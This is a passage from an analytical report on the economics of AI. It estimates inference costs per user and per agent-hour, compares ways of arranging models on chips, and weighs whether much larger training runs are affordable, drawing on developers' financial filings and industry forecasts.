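That division ignores how the other 99 users affect the speed. Suppose each network is a mixture of experts built like A.X K2, with 688 billion parameters stored at 4 bits, or 344 gigabytes. Each user has 100,000 tokens of stored context in each network, at Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token. The chips are Blackwells, each with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, running at the efficiencies Epoch AI measured.

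For one user, the chips fetch only the 33 billion active parameters at each step. A second user's token will probably need different experts. If each token's 8 experts were chosen at random from the 256, 100 users' tokens would together need 96% of the experts. The chips would then fetch about 660 billion parameters per step, 20 times as many as for one user. Traffic per user would therefore fall to a fifth of the single-user level, compared with a hundredth in a dense network.

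| Speed for each user | Simultaneous users | Cost per user-hour, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 165 tokens per second | 1 | $72 |
| 100 | 6 | $12 |
| 60 | 18 | $4.00 |
| 35 | 50 | $1.44 |
| 25 | 100 | $0.72 |
| 20 | 149 | $0.48 |

The 72-cent price is therefore possible, but at a speed of only 25 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, but slow for an agent that must write thousands of tokens before it acts. Getting 100 tokens a second instead of 20 costs a user 25 times as much per hour and five times as much per token. Memory capacity separately limits the number of users to about 330, or 125 if each has 262,000 tokens of context.

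These numbers exclude the work of reading new input, which would raise the cost, and some methods of speeding up the writing, which would lower it. "Simultaneous" means that the networks are writing for all these users at the same moment. Most customers spend most of their time reading, typing or sleeping, so capacity for 100 simultaneous users could serve many more than 100 subscribers, but customers tend to be busy at the same hours. The Belgian research centre imec suggests running automated jobs at night on chips that a company is already paying for.

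Actual prices show a similar premium for speed. In May 2026 Anthropic charged six times its standard rates for a fast mode, according to Digital Applied's pricing guide (2026). Customers who accepted batch processing, with no promise of a quick reply, could pay as little as a twentieth of the normal price for stored input. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), which announces a test of AI hardware by researchers in Edinburgh and London, says that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

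### Several specialists or one general network

The premise about running costs depends on a broad system needing several large networks at once, but the same 24 chips can be arranged in other ways. Suppose a question needs three kinds of expertise, each taking 350 tokens, or 10 seconds of writing at 35 tokens a second. Each group of eight chips can write for 50 users at that speed, so three specialist networks can handle 150 streams of text in total.

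A single general network of the same size, spread over all 24 chips, can handle about 290. The chips fetch one set of parameters per step instead of three, which leaves more memory bandwidth for users' contexts. The developer can use this network in several roles, for example by asking it to draft a contract, then check the law and the figures.

| Arrangement on 24 chips | Time to answer | Chip cost per 1,000 answers | Hourly cost of the smallest installation |
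|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, all working at once | 10 seconds | $4.00 | $72 |
| Three specialists, working in turn | 30 seconds | $4.00 | $72 |
| One general network, three roles at once | 10 seconds | $2.07 | $24 |
| One general network, three roles in turn | 30 seconds | $2.07 | $24 |
| A router that picks one specialist | 10 seconds | $1.33 | $72 |

The general network costs half as much per answer as the three specialists if it is equally good, but it may have to be larger to match them. Covering three domains without loss of quality takes about 1.3 times as many parameters, according to the scaling law that Longpre and colleagues fitted to languages. A general network of that size would still handle about 260 streams on the same chips. It can also use one stored context for all three roles, while each specialist has to process the conversation separately and store its own copy.

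Running three models one after another costs the same as running them at once, because the chips generate the same number of tokens either way. It takes three times as long, but it may be unavoidable if the second model uses the first one's answer as input.

The router is cheapest because it runs only one specialist per request, on the assumption that one is enough. OpenAI used a router in GPT-5 to choose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length. The idle networks do no computation, but they still occupy their chips. If 80% of requests go to one specialist, its eight chips fill up while the other 16 are mostly idle, and the cost rises from $1.33 to $3.20 per 1,000 answers. The operator could instead load each network only when a request needs it, but loading 344 gigabytes at 10 gigabytes a second, an assumed speed for ordinary storage, takes 34 seconds, which is too long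 for a conversation. Whenever the router picks the wrong network, the operator also has to pay for another run, and the answer is delayed.

With few users, the last column matters most. A hospital that wanted a private system for a single ward would pay for 24 chips if it ran three specialists, or eight if it ran a general network, however few questions the staff asked.

### A slow network guiding a fast one

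Robots have the tightest deadlines. A robot that is about to drop a cup has to correct its grip within a few hundredths of a second, and no large language model can write out a plan that fast. Designers therefore divide the work between two networks that run at different speeds.

The American robot maker Figure described one such system, Helix, in February 2025. A network of 7 billion parameters interprets the camera images and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. A network of 80 million parameters turns the larger network's latest output into movements 200 times a second. At two bytes per parameter, running the large network alone 200 times a second would require reading 2.8 terabytes of parameters every second, which would use most of an H100's memory bandwidth. The pair reads about 0.14 terabytes a second, a twentieth as much, and Figure runs both networks on low-power chips inside the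 robot.

The saving lowers quality, because the small network acts on an interpretation that may be an eighth of a second old and can do little about anything the large one missed. Even so, the arrangement makes the extreme case from the early debate seem a poor guide. In that case, each robot needs 10,000 high-end chips, which would cost $30,000 an hour at $3 each. A robot needs quick reactions and sometimes difficult reasoning, but rarely both in the same hundredth of a second. If a hard decision needs a much larger model, the robot can send the question to a data centre and share that model with other users.

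Speculative decoding similarly divides the work of writing text between models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass, keeping those consistent with its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing for a given batch size but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up reading prompts. The gain disappears when the batch is so large that arithmetic limits the speed, so the method helps most when the deadline is short and the batch is small.

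### Teams of agents

A team of agents usually consists of many copies of one network, each with its own context and part of the job. The copies can share a single set of parameters in memory, so a team of 50 needs far less than 50 times the hardware of one agent. But the number of tokens grows. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team of agents about 15 times as many, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA já consomem 5 vezes mais tokens que humanos* (2026). A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. It can finish sooner if the job divides into independent parts, but agents that must wait for one another add cost and save little time.

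Token use varies enormously with the task. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which programming agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as chat and simple questions about code. Most of those tokens are probably text the agents reread, which costs less per token, so the bill should rise by less than the token count.

This growth has cancelled the benefit of lower prices for some buyers. Zhu (2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices for more than 3,000 models in *The Price of Intelligence*. Each year, the price of the same model fell by about 10% and the price of a given quality fell by about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. These results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks suspected of having leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but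 it moved the measured yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the whole effect. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of these trends than for their speed.

### How many agents a chip can run

FLOP/s is a poor measure of a chip's capacity to run agents because memory often sets the limit. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also accounts for memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300, the newer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, can do the work of eight H200s from the previous generation. This is a much larger advantage than its peak speed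 suggests.

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the capacity of all the AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while their 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6 times. The gain from H200s to Blackwells was unusually large, and Nvidia's next step, to the VR200, is about 2.2 times on the index. The index is a measure of what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

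Measured results vary even more with the model and the required speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the recorded work of programming agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at set speeds. According to Forkast, the slowest level requires 20 tokens a second and a first token within 10 seconds for 95% of requests, while the fastest raises the speed to 180 tokens a second and cuts the wait to 3 seconds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results for one large model, which Nvidia identifies as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200.

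At $3 an hour for a GB300 and $2 for an H200, an agent costs about 5 cents an hour on the GB300 and $1.43 on the H200. This gap is far wider than the eightfold difference in Epoch AI's index, probably because such a large model leaves an H200 system little memory for the agents' contexts. Electricity costs less than a tenth of a cent per agent-hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on the 91,507 agents per megawatt that Forkast reports at the slowest level.

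### How many agents the world's chips could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. It takes projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the bottleneck in chip production, calculates how many GB300s or equivalent chips that memory could supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

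With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as an employee on a 40-hour week, so about 33 million to 170 million agents would be running at once. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

The range for the leading models is fivefold because developers don't publish the models' sizes or how many users share a chip. The estimate also assumes every chip runs agents all the time. In practice, companies will use many chips for training and research, and data centres may not be ready when the chips arrive.

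Supply on this scale doesn't guarantee low prices. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. It based the demand estimate on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes.

### What an agent costs per hour

Li and Bye also calculate that if only 20% of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. A fifth of 33 million agents running all year would total 58 billion agent-hours, and a fifth of 170 million would total about 300 billion. Customers would pay about $45 per agent-hour if the lower revenue goes with the smaller number of agents, and about $18 if the higher revenue goes with the larger number. The opposite pairings give $91 and $9, so the estimate is rough.

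List prices give a similar figure. According to DoiT, Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Suppose an agent writes 35 tokens a second continuously and, after every 500, uses a tool, reads 1,000 new tokens and rereads 100,000 stored ones. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal input price, an hour costs $3.15 for writing, $1.26 for new input and $12.60 for rereading, or about $17 in total. With 262,000 stored tokens, the total is about $37.

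Most agents are less busy. *What Running AI Agents Actually Costs in 2026*, an industry blog post, repeats Anthropic's example of a one-hour session that costs about 71 cents. The agent writes only 15,000 tokens in that hour, about 4 per second. An hour of agent time on the same model can therefore cost less than a dollar or tens of dollars, depending on how many tokens the agent writes and how much context it has to keep.

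The developer's own cost is much lower. If Li and Bye assumed that each chip runs 57.5 DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. Each of those chips would run one to five agents on a leading model, so at $3 per chip-hour, an agent-hour would cost $0.60 to $3.00 in chips.

### Why list prices differ from the developer's cost

A list price has to cover the chips that produce the answer and help pay for research, training, and the extra chips that handle the busiest hour but sit idle at night. If a leading developer kept 85% of the list price after serving costs, as Anthropic did of its revenue, then $18 to $45 per agent-hour would imply a serving cost of $2.70 to $6.75. That is more than the chips would cost at full load, which makes sense if they are often partly idle.

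An analyst quoted by the software company Arize argued that if the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is profitable at $4.40 per million output tokens, developers that charge several times as much could have margins above 90%. This assumes that their models cost no more to run, which nobody outside those companies can check. But the research firm PitchBook concludes in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) that the cheapest sellers charge less than it costs to serve their models. Arize says subscriptions can also lose money on the heaviest users, even when the same developer profits from customers who pay per token.

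List prices are hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. DoiT reports about 1.88 tokens per English word for Opus 5 and 1.17 for OpenAI's tokenizer. At those rates, a million words would cost about $47 from Opus 5 and $35 from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Opus 5 has the lower price per million tokens ($25, compared with $30 for Sol).

### An agent's hour and a person's

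The median American software developer earned about $64 an hour in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A busy agent costs less than that at list prices ($18 to $45 an hour), and far less at the model developer's own cost. These hourly figures understate the agent's advantage, because employers also pay for benefits and office space, and agents often work faster than people.

An hour of an agent's work may produce nothing usable, which favours the person in a cost comparison. If an agent costs $30 an hour, takes two hours per task and succeeds half the time, each success costs $120 on average. If a developer on $64 an hour then spends half an hour checking each of the two attempts, the total rises to $184, nearly the price of three hours of the developer's time. For agents that succeed nearly every time, or whose work software can check, the same calculation strongly favours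 the agent. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

### The price of the Navier–Stokes result

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked about 880,000 agent-hours. The actual total is probably lower, because some agents may have started late or finished early.

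| Basis for the price | Per agent-hour | 880,000 agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at full load | $0.60–3.00 | $0.5–2.6 million |
| Serving cost at an 85% margin | $2.70–6.75 | $2.4–5.9 million |
| What customers would pay | $18–45 | $16–40 million |
| What customers would pay, widest range | $9–91 | $8–80 million |

OpenAI used its own chips, so the first two rows are the better guide to its spending. It spent a few million dollars at most if its model cost about as much to run as those on sale. An outside customer would have paid tens of millions at list prices for the same work. OpenAI has not published a cost, and its agents may have used a larger model or run at higher speed, either of which would raise the cost per hour. The total also leaves out earlier attempts and the researchers' time.

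If each agent had used one chip, the effort would have occupied 10,000 Blackwell chips for less than four days. Measured by peak speed, those chips equal about 25,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025. Renting the chips would have cost $2.6 million, at most about 0.5% of the estimated cost of training GPT-6 Astra. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work as many hours as the agents, and would earn $56 million at $64 an hour.

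## Judging whether the cost is prohibitive

Someone who calls a cost prohibitive may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test:

- Cash: a developer cannot gather the money from its customers, savings, lenders and shareholders.
- Return: the developer has the money but expects to earn back less than it spends.
- Capital: developers and their suppliers together need more than the world's investors will provide.
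- Substitution: a cheaper route gives nearly the same result.

A university cannot afford a $1 billion training run, even if the model would sell well. A company with $100 billion in the bank can afford one, but it should still refuse if a rival could match the run a year later for a quarter of the price.

We apply the tests to a final training run that costs $1 billion, the top of the range for GPT-6 Astra, and then raise that cost to $10 billion and $100 billion. We also assume that the run accounts for a tenth of the developer's spending on R&D compute, about the share that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI.

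| | Today | Ten times the dollars | A hundred times the dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| All R&D compute, if other research stays level | $10 billion | $19 billion | $109 billion |
| All R&D compute, if other research grows as the square root of the run | $10 billion | $38 billion | $190 billion |
| All R&D compute, if other research grows in proportion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
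| Buying the hardware for the run | $5.5–11 billion | $55–110 billion | $550 billion–1.1 trillion |

The last row uses current prices and a run of four to eight months. Whoever buys the hardware keeps it for other work afterwards.

### Who pays for training now

The best evidence on cash and return is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* give its figures for the first half of the year, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* gives the third-quarter figures that Anthropic added in November. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) collects newspaper reports on OpenAI's latest presentation to investors.

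| Billions of dollars | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 | 10 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 9.9 | – |
| Part spent on serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | – | – |
| Operating result | −2.1 | −0.69 | −0.57 | – |
| Adjusted operating result | – | – | +2.5 | −10.9 |

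Investors paid for Anthropic's training in early 2025. After covering the costs of serving customers, marketing and partners' fees, the company had about 2% of its revenue left, or roughly $20 million, but used at least $1.2 billion of computation on training, research and internal work. A year later it had 66% left, or $10.7 billion, and used at least $5.9 billion of computation for the same purposes. Customers now pay for all of that computation and nearly all of the company's other costs.

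In the third quarter, customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones. Revenue per dollar of computation, which had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, fell to about $1.71. The operating loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

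Little of Anthropic's much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, came from the cost of models. The Tribune attributes $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. The notes gained value because the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for the company.

OpenAI still depends on investors. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, down from $2.50 in the second. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, but this difference cannot explain the gap in profits. All of Anthropic's marketing and partner costs came to $3.2 billion in the first half, so subtracting the cloud companies' fees would cut its revenue by a fifth at most and leave its operating loss unchanged.

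### Whether a developer has the money

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so it had used up very little of that money, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out. On 18 November, it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). (Reports of $81.3 billion include shares that existing holders sold.) A private sale added $26 billion, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. Added to the June balance, the two sales make about $237 billion.

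A $10 billion run (the tenfold step) would take 4% of the money Anthropic has, and a $100 billion run (the hundredfold step) would take 42%. If spending on the rest of the research grew in proportion, the tenfold step would take 42% and the hundredfold step would cost four times what Anthropic has. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computation in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A $10 billion run would cost a fifth of that, and a $100 billion run would cost twice as much as the budget.

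Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a later version of the prospectus raised the total to $900.9 billion.

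These commitments mostly pay for the chips and data centres that would do the training, so adding the price of a training run to them would be double counting. A $10 billion run would use a seventh of what Anthropic has agreed to buy for the coming year. From late 2027 to the end of 2030 the commitments average about $116 billion a year, so a $100 billion run would use most of a year's capacity and leave little for customers or other research.

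The risk is that Anthropic will have too few customers to cover the computation it has committed to buy. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the chips. The contract with SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion, is much more flexible, since either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Computation cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. To keep it at that share, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year in the late 2020s.

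The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* puts Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, at $81 billion in October. If revenue stayed there, Anthropic would fall about $50 billion a year short after partner and marketing costs, even before paying its staff. Its savings could cover that shortfall for about four years at best. Dario Amodei said early in 2026 that if he misjudged growth by a year, "then you go bankrupt". The money raised since then gives him more room for error. OpenAI may have less room. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's commitments in late 2025 at $1.4 trillion, which is 28 times its present run rate of $50 billion. Anthropic's commitments are 11 times its run rate.

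AI developers do not have to raise the money for hardware themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips on a five-year lease. A company created for the deal is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors in stages to buy the chips, and Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Developers of five data centres borrowed another $15.2 billion in a similar way, with Google backing the rent.

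Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom protects and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. At 8.5%, interest on the $24 billion would be $660 million a year higher. Part of that difference reflects the order of repayment, so Broadcom's promise is worth somewhat less than $660 million a year. The lenders of the $4.5 billion accepted some direct risk on Anthropic in return for the higher rate, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computation at the leading developers. Anthropic announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year.

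Broadcom has since announced a second deal, worth $63 billion. The two deals come to about $98 billion, which is within the range of hardware costs for a tenfold step. A hundredfold step would need six to eleven times as much.

### Whether the run earns back its cost

A developer that keeps 66% of its revenue after serving and selling costs needs $15 billion in sales to recover the cost of a $10 billion training run, and $152 billion for a $100 billion run. If sales must also cover other research, and spending on that research grows as the square root of the run's cost, the developer needs $58 billion and $288 billion, respectively.

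Developers have little time to earn that revenue. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, then versions 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by September 2026. If a developer has to recover a model's cost within a year, the tenfold step needs less revenue than Anthropic's $81 billion run rate, and the hundredfold step needs three and a half times that rate. One year is a harsh assumption, because methods and training tasks remain useful after a model is retired.

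The return on a new model is best measured against what the developer would earn without it. Some of the new model's sales only replace sales of the old one. But if customers would otherwise have left for a rival, keeping them is part of the return. Across the industry, that part cancels out, because the customers one company keeps are ones another fails to win. Each developer can therefore have a good reason to spend more even when developers collectively earn a poor return.

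When chips are scarce, training on them costs a developer not only the rent but also the sales it could have made by using them to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.84 for every dollar of computation it spent on serving customers. At that rate, $10 billion of chip time would have brought in $68 billion. Anthropic probably could not have sold nearly that much, since $10 billion is twice what it was spending on serving in a year. Even so, lost sales may be a stronger reason than rent to keep a training run small. If demand is weaker than expected, however, a developer that must pay for idle chips anyway can train on them at little extra cost.

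Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argued in April that AI companies have a structural problem with margins because every new customer adds to their computing bill. The prospectus weakened that argument considerably, since Anthropic's serving costs rose 2.3-fold in a year while its revenue rose 14-fold. However, the shortage may have made this result look better by keeping serving costs down, and competition could yet reduce prices. OpenAI has cut its prices and launched a model at half the price of two others, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The analyst Jay Goldberg, quoted in Hindustan Times, expects any return to profit at Anthropic to last only a quarter or two.

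The main reply to the sceptics is that revenue is growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye add that growth could slow if programming agents caused a single burst of demand that is now ending. Anthropic's quarterly growth has already fallen from 144% to 47%, though 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year.

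Investors' expectations require much slower growth than that, but for longer. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. The company's shares went on sale at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At the same ratio, that would require $540–700 billion of revenue, which means growth of 60% to 70% a year for four years. Somewhat less revenue might be enough, because the margins in the prospectus are higher than the gross margins of 40% to 50% that PitchBook assumed.

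### Whether investors will supply enough

Much of Anthropic's money and credit comes from the companies that sell it chips. Amazon and Google have invested about $41 billion in it, and it has promised to pay them at least $224.5 billion for computing. Such arrangements, which critics call circular deals, make a developer's ability to pay depend on its suppliers' finances, and those are getting tighter.

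Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if those trends continued. After that, the group would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing its spending. The date shifts by about a quarter depending on the period used to estimate the trends, and it varies considerably by company. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. All five remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of hardware over several years.

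Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and little growth from then to 2030. Hardware for a tenfold step would take 5% to 10% of the 2027 figure. Hardware for a hundredfold step would take 50% to 100% of it, or 12% to 24% of the $4.6 trillion forecast for 2027 through 2030. On those forecasts, one developer might just manage a $100 billion run by 2030. Five developers could do so at once only if their runs were long and used most of the new hardware.

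This total also explains why The Information and Epoch AI appear to disagree. The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck and cites projections that data centres could need almost $7 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI's case study covers one developer's next project. Lenders can easily finance that project and still refuse to finance similar projects for every developer.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how OpenAI's computing power could grow about fourfold a year through 2025 while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they could keep growing faster than the total. If two companies start with 20% and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80%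 in five.

If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales now do, the two companies would reach 80% in three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with cheaper chips. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 7% of last year's world output of $118 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Progress would continue if spending grew more slowly, because even level spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

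Whether investors supply the money depends on what the hardware earns. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, estimated in spring 2026 that direct AI revenue covered only about 15% of AI capital spending. Revenue has since grown. In June, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye, all generative AI was earning $175 billion a year, or 23% of the hyperscalers' spending for 2026. Since the hardware lasts for years, it is fairer to spread its cost over its useful life. If everything the hyperscalers bought from 2024 to 2026 lasts five years, it costs $287 billion a year, still well above $175 billion. But some of that hardware runs advertising and ordinary cloud services, which bring in revenue of their own.

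Dubach also warns that rapidly falling inference costs may leave today's chips worthless before their owners have paid for them. But the rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that this isn't happening so far. Inference costs are falling partly because of better software and smaller models, which run on existing chips and make them more useful. A drop in demand would be a greater danger to chip owners than falling inference costs.

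Investors became more nervous in the autumn. Shares in chip makers and cloud companies came under pressure in the weeks before Anthropic's sale. The Business Times attributes this to high valuations, the rising cost of infrastructure and Jensen Huang's sudden resignation from Nvidia. BOL News reports that Armina Rosenberg, a fund manager hoping to receive Anthropic shares, spoke of a "genuine wall of worry".

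Anthropic sold its shares in the middle of this, at a price above the $70–78 it had first asked for. Investors were therefore still paying for AI, although they valued the company at $1.5 trillion after some had talked of $2 trillion. When share prices fall, raising money becomes more expensive before it becomes impossible. Raising $100 billion means selling about 7% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but 20% of one worth $500 billion. Lenders may react more abruptly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may deliver chips late or not at all if they lose access to credit.

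### Whether a cheaper route will do

The simplest way to spend less is to wait. If the cost of training a model to a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, as trends in chips and algorithms suggest, a rival could match a $10 billion run for $2.2 billion after one year and $500 million after two. For a $100 billion run, the figures are $22 billion and $5 billion. Paying for a large run now therefore buys a lead over rivals, and it makes sense only if that lead is worth the price.

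Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can also learn from a closed model's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms, and Mint says these probably include laboratories training their own models on Claude's output.

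Yet many buyers pay for a four-month lead. China's six leading AI companies, which include the makers of several strong open models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Revenue understates how much people use open models, because they are cheap and anyone can run them. Still, the revenue gap shows that nearly equal models have not yet taken away the leaders' income. That could change if buyers decide that cheaper models are good enough for most of their work, and they are good enough for more of it each year.

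For a developer that wants to stay ahead, improving its methods is cheaper than scaling up. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and Anthropic did it for most of its 2026 models, although both could have afforded a somewhat larger run. Judging by these cases, a tenfold increase in spending on a single run is less likely to be ruled out by a lack of money than by the availability of a cheaper alternative, at least until the gains from better methods slow down.

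### Whether breadth pays for itself

Adding a domain after pretraining costs about $4.2 million at mid-range prices, including computation. At a 66% margin, $6.4 million of extra sales would cover that cost. About 250 customers each paid Anthropic more than that in the year to September, at least $10 million apiece. Adding a hundred such domains would require $640 million of extra sales, less than 1% of the company's revenue run rate, and adding a thousand would require 8%.

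A developer can also add the most valuable domains first and stop when the next one would cost more than it would earn, so breadth alone can rarely make the total cost prohibitive. The exception is a product that customers will buy only if it does everything, such as a complete replacement for an employee. The developer must then pay for every skill in the job before earning anything.

It is harder to show that breadth has raised revenue. More than half of Anthropic's larger customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. But neither figure separates use in new subjects from increased use for programming, which has driven much of the company's growth.

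OpenAI is, if anything, a counterexample. It sells to consumers, advertisers, banks and other businesses, yet it earns less than Anthropic and loses far more. Its wide audience is expensive mainly because only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of its weekly users, pay. That expense comes from whom OpenAI serves rather than from how many subjects its models cover.

The potential market is large. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic estimated the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025 at $40 trillion. Customers would pay far less for a machine to do that work. Anthropic's revenue run rate is 0.2% of that estimate. The share price seems to require $540–700 billion in revenue, which programmers alone could not supply unless they spent vastly more than they do now, so investors are in effect betting that one model will sell in many fields.

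### Prohibitive for whom

Anthropic, OpenAI and the largest technology companies can afford a $10 billion run, but nearly everyone else cannot. You and Bye found that every other company devoted to developing models had annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, so the run would cost each of them more than ten years of revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn roughly $10 billion a year from AI, though some of them belong to groups with other income.

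Few companies can pay these costs, and those that can already hold much of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta used somewhat less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Companies that lead also tend to stay ahead, because better models bring in revenue to buy more chips.

No developer could prudently pay for a $100 billion run today. Amazon's operating cash flow was $148.5 billion in the year to March, so even Amazon would have to spend two-thirds of a year's operating cash flow on the run. By 2030, a few companies might be able to pay for one if revenue grows as investors expect.

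Organizations that can't afford to train the largest models can still use them, or download a slightly older equivalent. Which organizations can afford it can also change. At the start of 2025, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $1 billion, so a $10 billion training run would have cost it ten years of revenue at that rate.
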